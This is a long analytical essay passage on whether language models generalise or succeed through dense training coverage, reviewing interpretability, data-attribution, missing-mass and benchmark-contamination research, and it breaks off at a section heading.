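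Nikankin and colleagues found individual neurons that responded to simple patterns in the numbers, rather than a table or a column-by-column procedure. One neuron, for example, became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. The answer 158 scored highest because many neurons, responding to different patterns, each raised its score. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule of this sort. They call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

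This fits poorly with the claim that abundant examples lead to a compact procedure. The rules are general in that each applies to many sums the model may never have seen, and a large enough set of them could cover every three-digit problem. But a rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with six-digit numbers. The coverage claim describes this kind of competence, which comes from overlapping rules of limited range instead of stored answers.

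The result is limited because Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers only up to about 1,000, used only problems that the models got right, and had the models answer at once, without written working. People also rely on quick associations for small sums and turn to a procedure for large ones. As shash42 argues, a model that can check its own work may find simpler and more general principles while it thinks. A model could thus use a bag of heuristics for single steps and a general procedure to combine them, much as the person with Levesque's Book B looks up single-digit sums and then carries. The study does not rule this out, and today's models do most of their harder arithmetic in writing or by running code.

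*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that memorising answers need not stop a network from computing them. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, or one in 400 of the possible pairs, and gave 5 per cent of the training sums wrong answers. By step 4,000 the network gave the right answers even to sums it had only seen with wrong ones. It began to memorise the wrong answers after step 5,000, whereas in grokking memorisation comes first. Even then, in about half of these cases, the researchers could read the right answer from an intermediate layer before the last layer replaced it with the memorised one.

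So a network can store particular examples without losing the more general skill. However, Du and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer. That digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers and is the easiest to get right with a rough rule. They also found that the network stored its wrong answers by slightly shifting the responses of heuristic neurons like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The general skill that the network kept may therefore have been a bag of heuristics itself.

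### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also find out what a model relies on by examining its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to a sample of 5 million of their pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line, the solution of a linear equation or the result of two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

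Removing each document and retraining would have cost far too much, so they estimated its effect with an *influence function*. If $f$ is the log-probability that the model gives to an answer, and $L(x)$ is the model's error on document $x$, then giving the document slightly more weight in training changes $f$ at a rate of about

$$-\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, show which changes to the model's weights would affect its answer and which would affect its error on the document. $H$ describes how much changing the weights would increase the error on the rest of the training data. Ruis and colleagues approximated $H$ because the exact version is too large to work with for models of this size.

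The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method instead. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 included documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in program code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers.

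Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from documents, and that developers may not need to cover every case. Their evidence counts against the idea that the models look up stored answers, but it counts less against the possibility that they succeed only on problems close to worked examples. Many of the influential documents contained similar arithmetic on other numbers, which is what such a model would use. The shared influence also held only within one type of problem, so documents about slopes did not generally help with equations. Ruis and colleagues also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80 per cent of the time.

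They also note that their sample covered only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed documents that contain the answers and are influential but rare. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank highly. Redundancy is a more serious problem. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, warns that influence functions may miss effects that appear only when researchers remove a whole group of sentences. If thousands of pages contain 7 − 4 = 3, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a low score even if the model has memorised the fact.

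Most of the 2026 follow-up work tests the tracing method, often on much smaller models, and does not repeat the finding on larger ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction or fact from a model's training data, then retrained the model to check that it had lost the corresponding ability. They then tested whether influence scores would have picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact.

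*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger bias in a simpler method that compares gradients directly. The method rated different questions with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, as similar (about 0.4, where 1 is identical), and the same questions in different formats as unrelated. Kim and colleagues note that their result concerns examples used in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, while Ruis and colleagues traced pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues had also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. The conclusion Ruis and colleagues drew still holds, but it is less certain what their scores measure.

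Changing the training data gives more direct evidence than tracing it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on procedural data (abstract data generated by simple algorithms) before ordinary text. The models then learned faster and did better on natural language, code and informal mathematics. Almost nothing users ask resembles this data, so coverage of users' tasks can't easily explain the gain. The effect may be fairly specific, though. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills.

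### Broad data against benchmark data

If variety matters as much as this view holds, data chosen to resemble benchmarks should produce narrower skill than data chosen for breadth. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does, but the paper's experiments support that conclusion only weakly.

Researchers trained four language models, each with 0.6 billion weights, on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. The first had broad data throughout. For the second, they replaced the first half of the data with a tenth of that half, repeated ten times. For the third, they had a larger model rewrite the first half in more common words and simpler forms, and convert all program code to JavaScript. The fourth had the broad data but a different learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training adjustment is. The narrowed data stood in for what benchmark-focused selection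 might do to training data, but none of the four models trained on material that resembled a benchmark.

Zou and colleagues compared these models using statistics of their weights and reported no test scores. One statistic, the share of weight matrices in a range often associated with good training, ended at 78.6 per cent for the broad data, 81.3 for the repeated data and 77.2 for the simplified data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule lowered it to 61.2. They also found irregularities in particular layers after training on simplified data, but the weight statistics don't show whether the model was worse at anything.

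Zou and colleagues' evidence about performance comes from three existing models that handle images and text. AndesVL scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL at reading charts (87.8 against 84.6) but far lower on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics (27.1 against 51.6). Zou and colleagues connect this unevenness with how little AndesVL's training changed the language model it started from. Yet InternVL3.5, whose training changed that same model about as little, had the highest MathVision score of the three, 54.4. The models also differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues call the comparison correlational. Their hypothesis about benchmark-focused data is reasonable, but no experiment has tested it yet.

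### What this view predicts

Under both views, a model should score well on familiar tasks, so the views differ only in what should happen on unfamiliar ones. If training has produced a general procedure, the model's errors should depend on how long or complex a task is, and hardly at all on how much it differs from the training data. Gains on one test should also carry over to others, for instance between two coding tests that have no problems in common. The model should also be able to do new mathematics and solve the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 if these use procedures it has learned.

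The views also imply different results when developers remove training data. A model with local competence should get gradually worse around each group of removed examples, while a model with a general procedure should barely change until the remaining data fall below some critical amount, and then lose the skill abruptly, as the networks of Varma and colleagues did. Adding more examples of well-covered tasks should improve a general model's performance on tasks that are not covered at all, but a local model should gain nothing on those tasks and might even get worse.

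## The case that real use is too varied to cover

People who hold the first two views accept that developers can place training examples close to nearly everything users ask. People who hold the third view think users' tasks are too many, and change too quickly, for any training set to keep up. If they are right, ordinary use would expose a model with only local competence, without anyone designing a test.

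### Counting possible tasks

Levesque's Book A, the table of sums for every list of twenty ten-digit numbers, shows how quickly possible inputs multiply. Each number can take $10^{10}$ values, so there are $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ lists, although any one of them fits on a single page. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, which means that each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. (The usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$, which makes things worse.)

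A partial table hardly helps. Levesque took $10^{20}$ entries to be the most anyone could store in 2009, and a table of that size would contain a randomly chosen list with probability $10^{20}/10^{200} = 10^{-180}$. But he also described a Book C, which uses the same amount of storage and works for every list. A device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and the reader adds the twenty numbers one at a time, looking up each step and keeping track of the carries. Levesque counts this as real addition. Covering the parts of tasks can therefore be feasible even when covering the whole tasks is not, provided that the model has a general way of combining the parts.

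Levesque argued that anything which gives the right sums for arbitrary lists of numbers must be adding, because looking up the sums is physically impossible, and that the same holds for unrestricted conversation. He did not conclude that machines would fail. The count therefore shows only that a model which depends on matching whole tasks will fail often if users' tasks vary this widely. If such failures don't appear, the same count supports the view that the model is generally competent.

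The obvious reply is that people don't pick tasks at random from everything they could type. If they only ever asked for the sums of the same ten thousand lists, a table of ten thousand entries would be enough. Levesque himself allowed that a sufficiently restricted conversation is easy to fake, for instance by playing a baseball fan who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" The argument therefore depends on the share of actual requests that fall outside the data, and estimating that share requires knowing how often each kind of task occurs.

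### Missing mass

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next task is of a kind never seen in training. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define it for samples from any large collection, such as the fish in a pond or the words in a language. Suppose that tasks of kind $k$ occur with probability $p_k$ and that developers collect $n$ examples at random from the tasks people bring. The expected missing mass is

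$$\sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^n,$$

since kind $k$ contributes only when all $n$ examples miss it and the next task is of that kind.

Developers don't know the probabilities $p_k$, but they can estimate the missing mass without them. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds of request seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. It works because any request in the sample could equally well have arrived last, and it would then have been new only if no other request in the sample was of its kind. If 300 requests out of 1,000 are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 30 per cent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the estimate can go wrong when the frequencies of rare kinds fall off very fast. But it converges on the right value for the slowly thinning tails that matter here, according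 to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018).

In many collections, including the words of a language, frequency falls roughly as a power of rank. Suppose that this holds for tasks, so that the $k$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1. After $n$ examples, developers have probably seen a kind if its expected number of appearances, $n p_k$, is at least about one. This is true up to a rank of about $K = n^{1/a}$. The missing mass is roughly the total frequency of all the kinds beyond that rank:

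$$\sum_{k>K} k^{-a} \;\approx\; \int_K^\infty x^{-a}\,dx \;=\; \frac{K^{-(a-1)}}{a-1} \;\propto\; n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on $a$. If $a = 2$, it shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so a hundred times more data cuts it tenfold. If $a = 1.1$, it shrinks as $n^{-1/11}$, so a hundred times more data cuts it by only about a third, and developers would need a hundred billion times more data to cut it tenfold.

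In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same law for a program that stores every example and fails on anything it hasn't stored, much like the addition table. With his constants, the missing mass after a million examples is about 0.1 per cent of the total for $a = 2$ and about a third of the total for $a = 1.1$. He also showed that with a fixed number $m$ of equally common kinds, the missing mass falls as $e^{-n/m}$. For ten thousand kinds, a hundred thousand examples reduce it to about 0.005 per cent. A narrow job with a fixed list of tasks is therefore easy to cover, so both sides can be right about some line of work.

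The derivation assumes that developers sample at random. Developers who know which rare kinds of task they lack can do better by seeking them out and paying experts to write examples. Training on the same data again does not help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about a similar model of learning, in which repeated passes create no new rare skills.

Like an average score, missing mass ignores how much harm each failure does. An excerpt in *Nautilus* from Levesque's later book, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, illustrates the problem with a series of numbers in which the most common value is 1. The average is 12 after five numbers and 100 after ten, because one huge value outweighs the others. Someone who estimates the harm from a model's failures using a sample might be misled in the same way.

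### Attempts to measure the tail

The true value of $a$ for AI use is unknown, partly because companies keep their records private. *Cortex* (2025), which proposes a way to store data for AI search systems, used Google Trends instead and found a few very popular topics and a long tail of less popular ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, put the exponent at about 1.2 for questions about code and documentation, and say that conversational requests hardly repeat. They support the figure only with references to earlier work. With an exponent of 1.2, a hundred times more data would cut the missing mass by a little over half.

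In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 next-word predictions by a very small language model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same internal mechanism. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas they had expected 1.08 from the rate at which larger models improve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result can't show whether developers could slowly reduce the tail of rare cases or would barely affect it. It also concerns the skills needed to predict the next word of a text, and users' tasks may have quite a different distribution.

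Even with complete records, the answer would depend on what counts as one kind of task. The most literal approach is to count every distinct prompt as its own kind. Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, gives an idea of the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from the site, and de-duplication removed about 20 per cent of the prompts on average. If 20 of every 100 prompts were removed, at most 40 had a duplicate, so at least 60 occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of prompts that occurred only once, which here is at least 60 per cent. That is far from complete coverage, though a developer with a much larger sample would have a smaller missing mass.

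Coarser categories can make real use look easier to cover than it is. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by a standard list of occupational tasks, and the ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of use on the company's chat site. Anthropic had earlier reported 24 per cent for the site and 32 per cent for businesses that connect to its models directly. Training data surely contain something under nearly every heading on such a list, but two programmers whose requests both count as fixing software may have bugs with nothing in common.

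A semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses them when a new question seems close enough in meaning. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested several on real search queries. Their own system kept wrong answers below 1 per cent of all queries, but could reuse a stored answer for only 6.9 per cent of them. A simpler rule that accepted any sufficiently similar question reused answers for 23 per cent, but exceeded the error limit. A model that interpolates between its training examples can adapt an old answer, which a cache cannot, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on coverage.

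A kind of request should be defined as broadly as a model can successfully generalize from one example. The first two views disagree about how far that is, so counting requests cannot settle the matter alone.

### Points outside the data

One can also picture each task as a point in space, instead of sorting tasks into kinds, and ask whether it lies between the training points, as in the sine-wave experiments of Hasson and colleagues. If the input is one number, it is obvious which new points lie between the old ones. If the input is many numbers, a common definition of "between" is inside the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

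Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. They rely on a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for $d = 100$ and about $6 \times 10^{27}$ for $d = 200$.

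They found the same pattern in real images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A trained image network described each picture with 512 numbers, and they kept a few of these at random. When they kept 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, but only 1 per cent did when they kept 30.

This is weaker support for the third view than it seems, because a new task can be outside the hull and still be very close to a training point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates that this can happen even in two dimensions. If all the data lie on a circle, every new point on the circle is outside the hull of the others, however near its neighbours are. A point may also be outside for a reason unrelated to the task. A photograph of a cat lies outside the hull if one pixel is brighter than in any training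 picture, though the photograph still plainly shows a cat.

Balestriero and colleagues themselves argue that being outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise, because image networks do very well on pictures outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of their result. He found that a network's last hidden layer uses only a few dimensions, and that most test items lie inside the hull there. But he too thinks the hull is the wrong criterion. The result from Balestriero and colleagues does count against any version of the coverage claim that takes "filling in between examples" literally, as one can for a sine wave, but it is little help in predicting whether users will see failures.

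### LeCun's long tail

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the convex-hull paper and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of the third view. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that people's questions resemble one another, so developers can probably cover "80% or whatever" of them by collecting data and training the model to answer well. But the prompts used in training are "a tiny, tiny, tiny subset of all possible prompts", and he argued that anyone can break the system by finding a prompt unlike those. He said developers can't train for every unusual prompt, and if they try, the model ends up as "a giant lookup table".

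This argument uses two different quantities. The share of all possible prompts that training covers is certainly tiny, but like Levesque's $10^{-180}$ it matters only if people choose prompts at random. The 80 per cent refers to what people actually ask. Fridman saw the difference and asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break the system. LeCun replied that the tail of rare prompts was very long, but didn't say how often models fail on them. His examples were a prompt with a string of random characters added and a question with a few words swapped into another language. An attacker would try the first, though bilingual users might well do the second.

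The figure of 80 per cent was a guess, but if it were right, a model that failed on everything in the remaining fifth would get one question in five wrong. That is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's experience of code that kept coming out fine. Either coverage in his field is much higher than 80 per cent, or models succeed on many tasks that their training doesn't cover.

LeCun has continued to make this argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that there are infinitely many questions and that covering more of them becomes "ridiculously expensive". Outside its training set, he says, a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". He applies this to pure language models, which he distinguishes from systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. According to Brown University (2026), he still sees the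 language-model approach as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

Another of his remarks fits the first view better. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, summarises him as thinking that models look smarter over time because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask. If so, users' questions fall in the tail less often, and the weakness LeCun describes is becoming harder to see.

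### Work that changes by laboratory and by day

Patel offers a more practical version of the third view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist who thought it would be a long time before AI could do her job. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook image classification problem that developers could easily train for.

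Patel thought the reply missed the point. A developer could train a model to recognise macrophages on slides prepared one laboratory's way, but the next laboratory prepares them differently, and both have many other small tasks like this. Building a separate training process for each wouldn't be worthwhile. He thinks people do a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and that these differ between workers and from day to day for the same worker. The tail in his example comes from ordinary tasks whose details vary with place and time, so a developer could have thousands of examples of a task and none that matches a particular laboratory's slides.

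Later in the same essay, Patel seems to doubt that the tail is so long. He imagines a million copies of a model working as consultants and asks whether the last one would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. The missing-mass calculation allows for both a long tail and a last copy that learns little of importance. If $a$ is 1.1, about a third of tasks are still of a new kind after a million examples. Each of those kinds is so rare that learning it helps almost no other client, though the client who brings such a task still needs an answer.

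One reply to Patel is that models can learn from what the user puts in the prompt. The biologist could show the model twenty labelled slides from her own laboratory, along with notes on how her colleagues stain them. A commenter on the essay suggests that training in enough different RL environments might produce agents that can work out unfamiliar situations as they go, keeping notes for themselves. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they inferred new rules from examples in the prompt, but only after training on enough different rules. On this view, developers don't need to cover every task. If a model can pick up any laboratory's conventions from a few examples, it is generally competent at that kind of work, and there is no gap for dense coverage to hide. If it can pick up only conventions like those in its training data, the gap remains,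 and the variety Patel describes may expose it.

The other reply is that developers can retrain on what users send. The same commenter imagines a company that deploys thousands of copies of a model, uses their reports to find which skills the model lacks, then builds training environments for those skills and updates the model. Such a system might need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job and still learn it sooner. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can practise in a thousand different wars.

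*The Leaderboard Illusion* offers some evidence that retraining works even though few prompts recur. Only 7.3 per cent of Arena prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9 per cent counting close paraphrases. The researchers then trained a small model on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data. On a set of Arena questions, it won 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a rival model, while a version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Another language model judged the Arena answers, so part of the gain may reflect style. The result still suggests that users' prompts fall into far fewer kinds than their wording implies, and that a developer can train a model to handle those kinds without making it better at much else.

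Retraining covers the tasks of the recent past, so how well it works depends on how fast use changes. Russian prompts grew from 1 per cent of Arena traffic in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a bigger change within a year, from conversations to long tasks that the model does largely by itself. A developer who updates a model every month can follow shifts like these quite closely. But the biologist's slides may look different tomorrow, so she would still have to rely on what the model can learn from her prompt.

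## Do near-copies of test questions raise scores?

The first dispute between the three positions is about how much of a model's measured skill comes from training items close to the test. A benchmark exercise might be to write a program that removes the odd numbers from a list. If the training data include an exercise to write one that returns a list's even numbers, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model could solve a problem nobody had written down before. Spiesberger and colleagues call the training exercise a *semantic duplicate* of the test exercise because it poses the same underlying problem in different words. They call the presence of such items in training data *soft contamination*. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they measure how common soft contamination is in one model's data and how it affects scores.

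### Searching a training set

Most companies keep their training data secret, so Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose developers publish theirs. They searched 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all of the far smaller data from later training stages, which includes about two million worked examples and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and the murder mysteries in MuSR, where the reader has to work out which of two suspects is guilty.

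An embedding model turned each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers then compared each benchmark item's list $u$ with each training text's list $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way. This ranked about 350 million texts for each item. From the top of the ranking they took a hundred candidates, either the closest hundred or a random hundred from the closest 0.1 per cent, and had a Gemini model judge whether each one posed the same problem. They also labelled a sample by hand to check the judge. Its mistakes mostly ran towards missing duplicates. For example, it rejected 30 per cent of the contest pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

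Every MBPP exercise and 75.9 per cent of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The closest text was a duplicate for only about 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems, so searching more candidates, or more of the pretraining data, would probably find more duplicates. MuSR had no semantic duplicates and ZebraLogic had few, but Olmo 3's RL data contained exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during RL, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason.

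These figures depend on a generous definition of a duplicate. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its supposed duplicate, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but seeing this takes some thought, and a model that makes the connection has arguably generalised. Pairs like this, with the same algorithm behind different problem statements, made up 63 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates that the researchers classified and 43 per cent of the MBPP ones. Plain rewordings in the same language made up only 10 and 19 per cent respectively.

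The judge also compared only the problems, not their solutions. In one published pair, the training item restates a contest problem about two players eating cakes, where the second player tries to limit how many the first eats. Its stored solution is a program in which the second player helps the first, so a model that learned it would get the test problem wrong.

### Why filters miss them

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by looking for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens that a training document shares with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues list the methods disclosed for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Where developers gave a length for these runs, it was between 10 and 20. Rewording a question breaks up the runs, and putting the same problem in a new scenario may leave none. None of the standard filters the researchers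 tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the semantic duplicates.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a scan of the models' data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. The scan found matches in at most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any source, but the paper says it will not find test items that someone has paraphrased or translated. A low count from such a scan is therefore weak evidence that soft contamination is rare.

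A cut-off on embedding similarity would not solve the problem either. Almost no candidates below a similarity of about 0.35 were duplicates, and between 60 and 85 per cent of those above 0.8 were. A high cut-off would therefore miss many duplicates, and a low one would throw away a lot of useful data. Spiesberger and colleagues had more success with models trained to judge pairs directly, which were right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time but still missed 11 to 16 per cent of the duplicates.

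Even exact copies of test questions still get into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (models that have had only pretraining) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with their official solutions and, in one case, a typing error. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four. Two of the others lost less than two points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to work out the answer to a question it has memorised.

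Researchers have studied contamination since at least 2020, when GPT-3's developers checked for runs of 13 words shared between training data and test questions. Early studies dealt mostly with exact copies. Some researchers searched open text collections for test questions, while others, such as Magar and Schwartz in 2022, planted questions in training data and measured the effect. In 2023 Yang and colleagues trained models on rephrased test questions, and in 2024 Riddell and colleagues compared how often the data duplicated a programming question with how well models answered it. Both groups examined whether a duplicate of a question helps a model answer that question. Spiesberger and colleagues also examined whether it helps with the rest of the test.

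### Training on duplicates of half a test

The researchers trained Olmo 3 further on near-copies of half the questions in each benchmark, then tested it on both halves. They used other models to help write the near-copies. For example, each MuSR mystery comes with an outline of its clues. The researchers could have a model write a new story from that outline, either as it was or after changing clues that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step reasoning for Olmo 3 to imitate.

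If the model had only learned to recognise particular questions, its score should rise on the half with duplicates and stay the same on the other half. The researchers also paired each benchmark with a *control benchmark*, a second test of a similar ability, to see whether any gain carried over. They call a gain *shallow generalization* if it extends to unseen questions in the same benchmark but not to the control.

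The table gives accuracy in per cent. A range covers the different ways of making the duplicates.

| Benchmark and extra training | Half with duplicates | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
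| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR results show shallow generalization most clearly. Accuracy rose by about 20 points, and the gain was almost the same whether the model had trained on exact or rewritten copies, and even for mysteries it had not trained on. The score on the control, a set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. Training on the texts in Olmo 3's data with the most similar embeddings left the MuSR score between 65 and 69 per cent.

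It is less clear that duplication itself caused the gain. For the unseen half of the mysteries, the duplicates were only new stories of the same type, so the result there shows the effect of practising one type of question. A similar gain would presumably appear even if none of the practice stories had a counterpart in the test. The comparison with similar texts doesn't settle this, because Olmo 3's data contained no mysteries of this type to choose from. Olmo 3's final score also depended on which model's reasoning it imitated. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6 per cent on these mysteries, and Olmo 3 scored about 86 or 87 after three passes through Claude's reasoning. With reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84 per cent, Olmo 3 scored 81 to 83. Olmo 3 seems to have learned a method for this type of puzzle from the model it imitated.

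On ZebraLogic, by contrast, exact copies helped on both halves but semantic duplicates did little. The researchers made these duplicates by rewording the clues, reordering them, or swapping the categories, for example from colours to shapes. When they made all three changes at once, accuracy fell by almost nine points on both halves. They tentatively suggest that the changes moved both the puzzles and the worked reasoning too far from the originals. They had also found that many of the supposedly unseen puzzles were in Olmo 3's training data before the experiment, which makes the result harder to interpret.

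On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other, as one would expect from memorising. Semantic duplicates raised the scores on those halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points. The gain also carried over to a related test, the control HumanEval, where the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, more than on MBPP. The researchers had asked for duplicates whose solutions took different approaches and had a comment above each line of code, and the model may have learned more about programming from these than from the originals. However, the groups of questions are small. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is only about one and a half times its standard error (treating the two scores as independent), so it could easily be chance. The gain on HumanEval is a little over twice its standard error.

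### Contamination at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates is artificial, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary data. In their search, about 40 per cent of the texts in the 0.1 per cent closest to an MBPP exercise were true duplicates. That is a rate of $0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$, or four duplicates per exercise in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a set of 10,000 examples, then compared training on this set with training on a clean one.

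After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models did better than the clean ones on the mysteries without duplicates. Olmo 3 scored 62.4 per cent, against 51.0 for the clean version. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two Alibaba models of similar size, scored 68.9 against 59.0 and 74.7 against 63.3. These gains of 10 to 11 points are the study's best evidence that soft contamination can inflate a held-out score in practice. The Qwen results are more convincing, because Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes and its later gap came partly from the clean version getting worse.

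Exact copies raised both Qwen models' scores on unseen questions about as much as semantic duplicates did. The models scored 99 and 100 per cent on the copied mysteries.

The rate is realistic for a single exercise but perhaps not for a whole test. Simple Python exercises are very common on the web, and one training text can duplicate several of them. The murder mysteries made up 5 per cent of the contaminated set, whereas Olmo 3's real data contain none. A developer who buys or generates practice material for a particular benchmark could easily reach 5 per cent, but this is less likely to happen by accident.

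The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They trained only small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The control benchmarks were also weak. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles, so a modest improvement in its reasoning might not have shown up there, although the Qwen3 model did improve modestly on them. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that has little to do with logic grids. The search also left out RL environments, where developers may now train models most heavily on tasks resembling tests. Olmo 3's data contain relatively few deliberate rewordings, so duplicates may be more common in the data of companies that produce rewordings on a large scale.

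Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found no such spread to other questions. They trained very small models, with at most 344 million weights, on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the score was practically zero for every model and every number of copies they report. This is probably because the models couldn't do the mathematics at all and could score only by reciting. Olmo 3, by contrast, could already solve two thirds of the mysteries, and it had a stronger model's worked reasoning to learn from. How much a near-copy raises a score seems to depend heavily on what the model can already do.

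### What each position can take from this

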